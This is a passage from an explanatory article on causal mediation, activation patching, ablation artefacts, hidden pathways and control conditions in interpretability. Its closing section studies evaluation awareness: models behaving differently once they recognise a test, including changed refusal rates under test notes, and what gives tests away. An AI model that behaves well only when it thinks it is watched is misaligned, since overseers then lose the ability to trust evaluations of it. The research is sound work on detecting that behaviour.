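Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network could produce the whole effect. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. They also tested attention heads on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the total for all 144 includes some cancelling out.

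The neurons also had far more effect together than separately. In GPT-2 small, their individual effects added up to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but some of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio, because proportional changes multiply. If ten neurons each double the ratio, their separate effects add up to 10, but their joint effect is 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023. They report that their results were robust to the choice of measure, though the size of the gap must depend on it.

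### Activation patching

Researchers now usually call this operation activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
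3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries some of the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the shift with the logit difference, LD, which is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome":

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

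The numerator is the natural indirect effect and the denominator is the total effect. A value of 0 means the copied activation changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

An evaluator can also patch in the other direction, by running the clean prompt and copying in an activation from the corrupted one. This disables the component instead of restoring it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two directions measure different quantities. (Confusingly, some researchers, including these, use the name "natural indirect effect" for the effect of disabling.)

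### When two routes interact

Suppose that swapping the token on an X-ray raises a classifier's score from 0 to 1, and that the effect passes through two internal units, P and Q. The swap switches both of them on. What an evaluator finds by changing P depends on how the later layers combine the two:

| How P and Q combine | Total effect | Switching on P alone | Switching on Q alone | Switching off P when both are on |
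|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pearl describes a patient who fits the second row. The patient's drug works only with aspirin, which the patient takes only because the drug causes headaches. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works. If the manufacturer changed the drug so that it no longer caused headaches, it would stop working for this patient.

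In the third row, an evaluator who switches off P sees no change and might conclude that the classifier doesn't use it. The same would happen with Q. The classifier fails only if the evaluator switches off both.

A null result therefore supports only a narrow conclusion. If switching on P does nothing, P isn't enough by itself, and if switching it off does nothing, P isn't needed as long as everything else is working. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, says that if a restored activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That conclusion would be wrong in the second row, where P carries half of what the classifier needs.

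### Backup routes in a real model

Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. Researchers have studied how it completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs much of the computation for this task.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each head in both directions, using prompts with unrelated names as the corrupted version. Restoring one head that copies the right name to the output raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other single head. But disabling it in an otherwise normal run lowered the difference by only 0.294. Restoring any one of the heads that help detect the repeated name did almost nothing, because the corrupted prompt had no repeated name to detect, yet disabling these heads did noticeable damage.

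Disabling more heads doesn't always do more harm. The logit difference fell by 4.75 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the 26 heads in the circuit, but by only 3.68 when they disabled all 144. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is disabled.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found similar redundancy by removing features, which are patterns in the activations that each respond to a particular name. Removing one feature lowered the model's preference for the matching name by 0.7, compared with a usual logit difference of about 3.7. But with fifteen of these features removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the prompts. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so information about the names could easily have taken another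 route.

Small edits make these problems less severe. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the effects of restoring and disabling a component can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the edit moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. When the edit only changed a noun from singular to plural, restoring and disabling gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. With unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

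### Activations that never occur together

Patching avoids inputs with grey squares or missing words, but it can put the network into a state that no input would produce. If P's value comes from one run and Q's from another, the later layers may receive a combination that never occurred in training. The same problem arises when a randomly drawn marker from one hospital is paired with an unusually bright film from another.

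Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such combinations are almost unavoidable. Suppose a network's natural states, described by two numbers, fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the numbers being swapped. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention in real models, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

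To disable a component without a matched prompt, evaluators need another replacement value, which raises the same difficulty as replacing part of an input. They can set the component to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another prompt chosen at random. They can also add random noise.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to a word with swapping in a similar one. On factual questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower, adding noise to the numbers representing the subject made the middle layers of GPT-2 XL look two to five times as important as swapping the subject did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal workings. In the task with John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on the right name for ordinary prompts. Adding noise to the second "John" reduced that to 26%, with 21% on the wrong name.

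That split could just be a sensible response to lost information, because the noise hides which name appears twice. But a further test by Zhang and Nanda makes disturbance more likely. They restored the heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. This brought back the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise, so something else must still have been wrong in the noised run.

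### The least damaging constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can do harm. It can delete information the model was using, or it can "spoof" the later layers by giving them false or contradictory information. A grey square placed over part of an image can cause a similar disturbance at the input.

To reduce it, they replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

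a* = the value of *a* that minimises E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how much the two differ. A constant contains no information about the input. So if another input-independent replacement, such as zero, changes the output more than the best constant does, Li and Janson attribute the extra change to spoofing.

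They tested this on the same task with names in GPT-2 small. The table shows the damage from the best constant relative to the damage from each other method, for the median component. It also shows how well each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from matched prompts, which changed only the names.

| Replacement value | Best constant's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
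|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average value | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

By this reasoning, spoofing causes nearly 90% of the damage from setting a typical component to zero, so an evaluator who used zeros would greatly overestimate the component's importance to the model.

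If every prompt in a test has the same right answer, the best constant can push the model towards that answer, making a component that normally computes it look unimportant. The definition also doesn't restrict the constant to the component's natural range, so an optimiser may find a value that works only because it is outside that range.

### Hidden pathways

An unnatural internal state does not always matter. Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless if it lies in a direction that does not affect the later layers, and pernicious if it triggers a computation that the network never performs on ordinary inputs. They build a small network to show how pernicious divergence can happen.

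The network has three units and assigns an input to class A if their outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, an evaluator adds the average A state minus the average B state, a common way of steering a model.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
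| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works both times, but in the first case only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would think the added difference had triggered the network's usual way of recognising A.

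Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered state to the nearest point between the natural A states. Doing so removes the effect here, and they take this as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural state. But the correction would also remove the effect in the second case, where the network used an ordinary unit, because the nearest point in this network is the average of the two A states, and the outputs for that average also add up to zero. Using averages as replacement values carries a similar risk, since the network doesn't classify the average of two A states as an A.

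Grant and colleagues' other remedy applies to methods that search for the direction in a network's activations that represents some property. They add a penalty that keeps the altered states close to natural states with the desired property. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a small artificial task, they replaced the search's usual goal of producing the expected answer with closeness to such natural states alone. The distance from the natural distribution was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual search, and accuracy was just as high. They caution that smaller distances make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

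### Testing for the wrong mechanism

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags activations that are far from their usual distribution. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect. This rule can't distinguish a hidden pathway from a real effect that involves an unusual activation.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well distance works by planting hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could become active when an intervention pushed the network into an unusual state. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them.

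On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Those successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway may need only a small push, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

Their alternative is to force each later unit, after the intervention, back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer is lost. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC in the three larger models was 0.39 to 0.70. A more elaborate version helped in only some of these cases.

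Methods that search for an effective intervention gave the most worrying results. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove units outside their range, 81–100% of the successes found by one widely used search method depended mainly on those pathways. The search rewards any route to the expected answer, much as ordinary training rewards any cue that predicts the label. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

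Planting pathways shows what could go wrong but not how often it happens. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range. But when they barred the search from the most obvious directions, about 30% of successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such units. This check would have missed nearly all pathways of the subtler kind, and the largest model had only 7 billion weights. Still, the results are fairly reassuring about copying activations between similar prompts.

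Comparing interventions at different positions within a model can also help rule out general disturbance as the cause of an effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions on a Gemma 3 model at the position that seemed to carry its stated confidence and at the position right after it. Activations drifted from normal by similar amounts in both cases, but the effects on stated confidence were very different. General disturbance is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the later layers are more sensitive to drift at the first position.

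### What a route says about capability

Causal mediation can help explain why removing a cue changes a model's output. Suppose that a grey square over the token lowers the X-ray classifier's score, and that an evaluator has found a unit that detects the token. The evaluator can leave the square in place and set that unit to the value it had on the intact image. If the score recovers, the square lowered it through the token detector, and general disturbance elsewhere in the network probably contributed little. If the score stays low, the square may have lowered it by another route, or the detector may affect the score only in combination with another unit that the square also switched off. Even a recovery leaves it unclear whether the detector reacted only to the missing token or also to the grey square itself.

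This is evidence about how one trained classifier produced its answer, but not about whether it could also diagnose pneumonia from the lungs. The same limit applies when the proposed mediator is a language model's evaluation awareness.

A model's success after a route is disabled is stronger evidence about its capability than a failure would be. GPT-2's 98% accuracy without fifteen of its name features shows that it can do the task without them. If it had failed, it might still have been able to do the task another way, given a different prompt or some training. Restoring an activation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If a copied activation makes a model answer "Paris", this shows that its later layers can turn that activation into the right answer, but the activation itself came from a different run, on a prompt that named the Eiffel Tower.

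Mediation gives researchers a way to apply Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, which discounts failures caused by parts of the system that play no role in success. For a photograph with parts blacked out, they could copy activations from the intact photograph into different layers and see which layers restore the correct label. If copying into only the last few layers is enough, the failure may still have started much earlier, because the copied activations already contain the results of earlier processing. A better test would keep the early layers' response to the visible parts of the photograph and remove only their response to the black squares. If the classifier then named the object correctly, it could recognise the object from the visible parts.

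## Control conditions that separate reliance from disturbance

Causal mediation requires access to a model's activations. An evaluator who can only submit inputs and read the answers can still learn a lot from control conditions. Some controls reproduce some of the removal test's side effects while keeping the cue, and others remove the cue in a way that has different side effects.

### Removing something irrelevant of the same size

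A matched control is an alteration of the same size and kind that leaves the cue in place. For the X-ray classifier, an evaluator could put the grey square over an empty corner instead of the metal token. If the score falls just as far, hiding the token probably contributed little to the original drop.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used such a control for edits to medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 questions, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The first figure alone therefore isn't good evidence of gender bias.

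Larger edits can change more answers even when they preserve the meaning. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the paraphrases to the size of each edit when they repeated a published study of two Llama models. Changing a patient's gender or style of writing had more effect than paraphrasing in only 5 of 120 statistical tests. The variation between repeated runs on the same prompt would have been too lenient a baseline. Against that baseline, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect, but 12 of those effects were no longer detected with the paraphrase control.

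These null results don't prove that the models ignore gender. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, and paraphrasing a medical text can change its meaning, which raises the baseline rate of changed answers and makes an effect of gender harder to detect. Counting changed answers also ignores which way they changed. In a separate test on biographies of professors and nurses, swapping the gender changed Qwen3-32B's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the person female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

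Two edits of equal size can also disrupt a model by different amounts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying the first token of the right answer raised the accuracy of language models by about 18 points, while a random token in the same place lowered it by 22.7. An evaluator who compared only these two conditions would credit the cue with about 41 points, though more than half of that difference came from the harm done by the random token. The paper explains this harm by saying that a wrong first token commits the model to an unrelated continuation.

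Another weakness of random deletion is that it may remove relevant material. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that had judged a piece of computer code to be vulnerable to attack. Deleting the 20% of words that one explanation method ranked highest cut the model's score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% cut it by 88%. The explanation may have been poor, but the random deletion may also have removed important words or done more damage to the code's structure. A single random deletion can't distinguish these possibilities, and even several may mislead. In *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), an effect was clearly above zero when measured against one set of eight random controls, but not when measured against the full sixteen.

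A matched control is also of little use if the main edit failed to remove the cue. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines a common procedure in which researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some quantity from a model's activations, then delete the direction the probe uses. In every case, a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy. When Jiang removed the quantity more thoroughly, with random deletions of the same dimension as a control, activations that had seemed irrelevant turned out to account for most of the model's performance on the task. The equivalent check for the X-rays would be to train a network to identify the hospital from images with the token covered. Zech and colleagues' results suggest that the network would succeed.

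### Changing the replacement value

Repeating a test with several replacement values can show that a result depends on one of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, repeats its main experiments with average activations in place of zeros. Suppose covering the token with grey lowers the classifier's score by 40 points, and covering it with realistic tissue lowers it by 12. If the tissue hides the token equally well, the grey itself caused at least 28 points of the 40-point drop.

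Getting the same result with different replacement values is weaker evidence, because the values may share a fault. For example, Jain and colleagues tried black, average and random colours, all of which leave a visible hole in the image.

### Removing the cue by degrees

An evaluator can also cover the token gradually, a tenth at a time, and plot the score. If the score stays level until the token becomes unreadable and then drops, while covering an empty corner changes nothing, the classifier probably relies on the token. A steady decline is ambiguous because disturbance also grows with the size of an edit, as the paraphrases showed. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) turned gradual alteration into a general test for importance maps.

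Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, use two such curves to put a limit on disturbance. They blurred photographs for ResNet-50 starting with the most important pixels, and then again starting with the least important. They call the total loss of accuracy *F* in the first case and *U* in the second, and divide each into a part due to missing information (*I*) and a part due to artefacts of the blurring (*A*):

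F = F_I + F_A,  U = U_I + U_A

If removing information never helps the model, the artefacts in the second case cannot cost more than *U*. If artefacts also depend only on how many pixels are blurred, the same limit applies to the first case, so

F − U ≤ F_I ≤ F

For example, if blurring the important pixels lowers the score by 40 points and blurring the unimportant ones lowers it by 12, missing information accounts for between 28 and 40 points of the drop. The pattern of blurred pixels may matter as well as their number, so Brocki and Chung also blurred each photograph using another photograph's importance map, and widened the range where this showed a difference. The ranges were still narrow enough to rank four importance estimators.

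Their "information" part combines lost information with reliance. The assumption that removal never helps can also fail. At a third hospital, where the tokens mean something else, hiding them might well improve the classifier's diagnoses.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) point out a further problem with curves that follow a ranking of features. One ranking gives the best set of every size only if the best set of *n* features is always part of the best set of *n* + 1. That fails if, say, two halves of a hospital's name are informative only together, because the best single feature may then be something else, while the best pair is the two halves. Removing more can also undo the effect of removing less. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed growing sets of components from language models, this happened for 11 to 28% of predictions, because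 later components compensated for the loss.

### People and fine-tuned copies

Showing the stripped inputs to people helps test whether removing the cue also removed information needed for the task. If radiologists can still diagnose pneumonia with the token covered, the image must contain enough evidence for the diagnosis. This doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the token or the grey square disrupted it, since people know to ignore the square. If the radiologists fail, the result is less informative, because a network may use evidence that people can't see.

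Fine-tuning a copy of the model on stripped inputs can reveal such evidence. But as with ROAR and inoculation by fine-tuning, the copy's score shows what is possible with the stripped input, not what the original model could do.

### Dividing a 40-point fall

An invented example shows how the controls can work together. Suppose an evaluator tests the X-ray classifier under these conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
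|---|---|
| Original model, whole X-rays | 90% |
| Original model, token covered | 50% |
| Original model, equal area covered elsewhere | 80% |
| Copy fine-tuned on X-rays with the token covered | 85% |

Covering the token costs 40 points in total. Covering something irrelevant costs 90 − 80 = 10 points, which is the estimate of general disturbance. The fine-tuned copy is used to grey squares but still scores 5 points below the original, so the evaluator attributes 5 points to lost information. The remaining 25 are the estimate of reliance: evidence for those answers was still in the image, but this model had been getting them from the token. (It relied on the token for the 5 points of lost information too, but there any model would have had to.)

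The calculation assumes that a square elsewhere disturbs the classifier exactly as much as a square over the token, and that it hides nothing useful. It also assumes that the copy makes full use of what remains and gains nothing else from its extra training. To check this last assumption, the evaluator could fine-tune another copy on whole X-rays for the same length of time. If that copy scored 93%, a better estimate of the lost information would be 8 points, leaving 22 for reliance.

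The estimate of reliance is also subject to sampling error from all four scores, since it equals 80 + 85 − 90 − 50, or 25 points. If each score came from a separate set of 400 X-rays, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. Using the same X-rays for all four scores would usually reduce that margin.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the parts add up. Suppose instead that the classifier uses the token when it can see one and otherwise examines the lungs, and that any grey square spoils its examination of the lungs. Some X-rays never had a token, so the evaluator can test all four combinations:

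| | No grey square | Grey square |
|---|---|---|
| Token visible | 90% | 90% |
| Token absent | 85% | 50% |

A square elsewhere has no effect here, because it leaves the token visible. With a fine-tuned copy at 85%, the earlier method would attribute 35 points of the drop to reliance, 5 to lost information and none to disturbance. Yet removing the token without adding a grey square lowers accuracy by only 5 points. The other 35 points are lost only when the token is missing and the square is present, so no division of the drop between these two causes is uniquely correct. If we remove the token first, we attribute 5 points to the missing token and 35 to the square, but if we add the square first, we attribute all 40 to the missing token and none to the square.

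This resembles the backup routes in GPT-2, where disabling one component can make another matter more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures such interactions in language models by comparing the size of the effect of removing a component from the intact model with the size of the effect after a chosen set of other components has already been removed. In the table, the corresponding figures for the grey square are 0 and 35.

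The parts can also overlap when a score falls to the level of guessing. If half of the X-rays show pneumonia, guessing scores 50%. A very disruptive square could lower the score to 50% wherever it was placed, and the method would then estimate disturbance at 40 points, lost information at 5 and reliance at −5.

### Planted cues

Nobody knows how much an ordinary model truly relies on a cue, so it is hard to tell whether an estimate like 25 points is right. To check a test, researchers can plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether the test detects it.

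In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in three datasets, two of film reviews and one of online comments. They added special tokens to copies of some texts and relabelled the copies so that the tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the others, a token determined the label only if a second one was present, or the order of two tokens did. Models trained on the original texts and the altered copies together scored almost 100% on new texts with planted tokens, while models trained only on the original texts scored 50%, the same as guessing.

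They then tried to find the tokens with several methods, including LIME, which here removes words and fits a linear model to the results. The table shows the share of planted tokens that LIME ranked at the top for BERT, averaged over the three collections.

| Planted cue | Words replaced by an "unknown word" token | Words replaced by the mask token | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 99% | 97% | 96% |
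| A token that needs a second one | 75% | 65% | 67% |
| Two tokens in a certain order | 75% | 72% | 66% |

Bastings and colleagues suspect that the "unknown word" token did best because it appeared during BERT's fine-tuning and the mask token did not. That would fit the concern about unfamiliar inputs. The lower scores for pairs of tokens may have a different cause, because a linear model adds up the effects of separate words and can't represent words that matter only together. A gradient-based method, which removes nothing, found at least 99% of the tokens in seven of the nine combinations of cue and collection.

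Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a cue in images by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal. This confirms that it had learned the cue, but a bird in front of bamboo would better test whether it relies more on the animal or the background. Most of the explanation methods highlighted the background. Even so, when 54 people used three of these methods to judge whether networks were fit for sale, they were unsure about this one.

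He and colleagues gradually increased the model's reliance on a cue. They trained a network to respond to a planted trigger and saved copies during training, with later copies responding more strongly. A good explanation method should highlight the trigger more in those later copies. In their example, the correlation between the strength of the response and the amount of highlighting was 0.979 for a gradient method and 0.607 for LIME. Every copy received the same intact images, so removal could not disturb the comparison itself, although LIME still removes parts of the image to produce its explanation.

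*Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images. The more often the block appears, the less the classifier needs to learn about the real objects, and the worse it does on images without a block. The paper's method, which hides concepts to measure their importance, tracked this decline fairly well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. These correlations show that the method ranks the classifiers roughly correctly, but not that it would estimate a figure like 25 points accurately.

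*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants cues in models that combine images and text. A marker in the image raised the share of the decision attributed to the image from 39.6% to 74.9%, and a line beginning "Site:" raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. The method flagged every case with the image marker and 73.8% of those with the text cue, with no false alarms. However, the test groups had at most 15 inputs each, and planted cues are probably easier to find than those that models pick up by accident.

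### Several alterations of the same tables

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, combined several kinds of alteration to INFOTABS, a collection of Wikipedia tables paired with statements. As in SNLI, a model answers "supports", "contradicts" or "neutral", but the premise is a table. Tables suit removal tests because a table with one row missing still looks ordinary.

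Gupta and colleagues first deleted table rows without regard to their relevance. Deleting a row can never justify some changes of answer, such as going from "supports" to "contradicts". A RoBERTa model made such unjustified changes to only 6.0% of its "supports" answers and 3.3% of its "contradicts" answers. They then deleted the rows that people had marked as relevant. For example, one table gives an album's release date as 29 March 1979, which contradicts the statement that it came out at the end of that year. Without the date, the answer should be "neutral". But the model failed to switch to "neutral" in 75.8% of cases where it had answered "supports" and 78.6% where it had answered "contradicts".

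After rows were deleted, the model usually kept its original answer. Disturbance is a poor explanation for this, since it would tend to change answers. The model may have relied on the wording of the statement, or remembered the facts from Wikipedia, which was part of RoBERTa's pretraining data. Deleting rows can't distinguish these explanations, so Gupta and colleagues also edited tables by hand to reverse the right answer. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 44.0%. In 11.8% of the edited cases, the model was right about the original table and wrong about the edited one, while a model that saw only the statement was wrong about the original. The wording is an unlikely explanation for these cases, which suggests that the model remembered the facts. In another 33.1%, the model made the same error but the statement-only model was right about the original, so the wording alone may explain the model's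 answer.

Some of the errors could still come from the model's unfamiliarity with edited tables. When the researchers checked one another's labels for these tables, about 87% were correct, so the tables generally contained what a reader needed. Fine-tuning the model on 300 edited tables raised its accuracy on other edited tables from 44.0% to 52.1%, but lowered its accuracy on the original tables from 72.0% to 65.6%.

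## Removing signs of a test from the prompts of alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations measure dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than skills such as diagnosing pneumonia or judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, an evaluator might give a model a chance to sabotage a research project and see whether it does. The unwanted cue is anything that gives away the test. A model with evaluation awareness may behave well only because it has recognised the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that it may also behave worse than usual because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Either way, the result is a poor guide to how the model treats real users, so evaluators try to remove these cues.

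Removing signs of a test can make a prompt less off-distribution, whereas adding a grey square to an X-ray makes it more so. The original X-ray is what a classifier would receive in a hospital, but a contrived sabotage scenario is already unusual, and removing its fake-looking details should bring it closer to ordinary use. An evaluator can rename a suspicious file without losing anything. But a chance to do serious harm is also a sign of a test, because ordinary users rarely offer one, and removing it may leave nothing to test.

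### Adding a note about the test

The easiest way to measure the effect of a test cue is to add one to an ordinary prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Every prompt began by telling the model that it was a helpful AI assistant, and four of the five versions then added a note. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the models' refusal rate.

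| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation with a score | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a machine-style tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews logged responses for compliance with usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The service logs responses to improve quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The note about quality is a matched control, since it mentions monitoring but no safety review. The note about the safety team had a 4.6-point larger effect on harmful requests, so monitoring alone can't explain the increase. Garg and colleagues attribute the difference to the suggestion of an evaluation. But the safety team note also mentions usage policies, and a reminder of the rules might make a model stricter whether or not it suspects a test. A note that stated the policies without mentioning a review would help separate the two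 explanations.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that telling models a grader will assess their response and telling them the situation is real can have similar effects. On average, 35 open models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests without a note, 13.2% with a note about the grader, and 12.2% with a note saying that the situation was real. If the models had behaved better only because they expected a grader, the second note should have raised compliance or left it unchanged. Perhaps both notes made the request seem more serious. Garg and colleagues had no note saying that the conversation was real, so their results don't rule this out.

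Hint tests of written reasoning have a similar design. An evaluator adds a hint to an ordinary question, such as a remark that the user favours answer C, then checks whether the model switches to C and whether it gives the hint as a reason in its written reasoning. The question is ordinary without the hint, so any disturbance must come from adding it. General disturbance would also tend to spread answers over all the wrong options, while reliance on the hint moves them to C.

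Recognising the test could still affect how openly a model admits using a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares cues in a user's message with cues in a tool's output. In their written reasoning, models committed more openly to preferences that came from the user. They also treated the exchange as an evaluation more often when the cue came from the user, in 2.7% of cases compared with 0.9%. Leaving out those cases never shrank the gap in openness by more than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The suspicions that models wrote down therefore don't explain the gap, although they may have had others that they didn't write down.

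### What gives a test away

An evaluator has to identify the signs of a test before removing them. One approach is to train a probe on a model's activations to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked in all six open models it covers, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But benchmark questions often have a rigid layout that ordinary messages lack, such as four lettered options, so a probe could learn only the layout.

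Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format and purpose of prompts separately, using an 8-billion-parameter model. Another language model rewrote real user messages as benchmark-style questions, and opening lines from a dialogue dataset served as casually formatted test items. The table shows how often two probes classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

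| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary messages | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe with the usual training was mostly detecting layout. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it. The other probe's results suggest, as Devbunova concludes, that a probe can learn the real context if its training data separate context from format. But the casual test items all came from one dataset and the rewritten messages all came from one rewriting model, so this second probe may have learned to recognise these sources. Neither probe flagged any of 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, although those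 are test items too.

Nayan and colleagues used the same four kinds of prompt but asked open models to classify them directly. The best AUC was 0.622. One Gemma model scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts and 0.508, about the same as guessing, on the controlled prompts. In another experiment, rewording a set of questions lowered this model's accuracy at identifying tests from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet a probe on its activations still separated the two classes almost perfectly. The probe may have relied on the subject matter, which the rewording preserved. Even so, a model that no longer identifies tests when asked may still distinguish them internally.

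Format may matter less as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In models with around 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved remembering a known benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt.

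Singh and Chaudhary also had a language model edit 200 prompts that the small models had confidently classified as evaluations. The edits changed the classification to "deployment" for an average of 54% of prompts in the three smallest models and 42.5% in the three larger ones. This fits the explanation that larger models depend less on wording. But the editor also added words associated with ordinary use, so the edits removed one cue and added another. And a model that changes its classification of a prompt might still respond to it the same way.

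Format remains a strong cue for much larger models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to distinguish evaluations from real conversations. The model's reasoning suggested it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py.

### A realistic setting for a suspicious task

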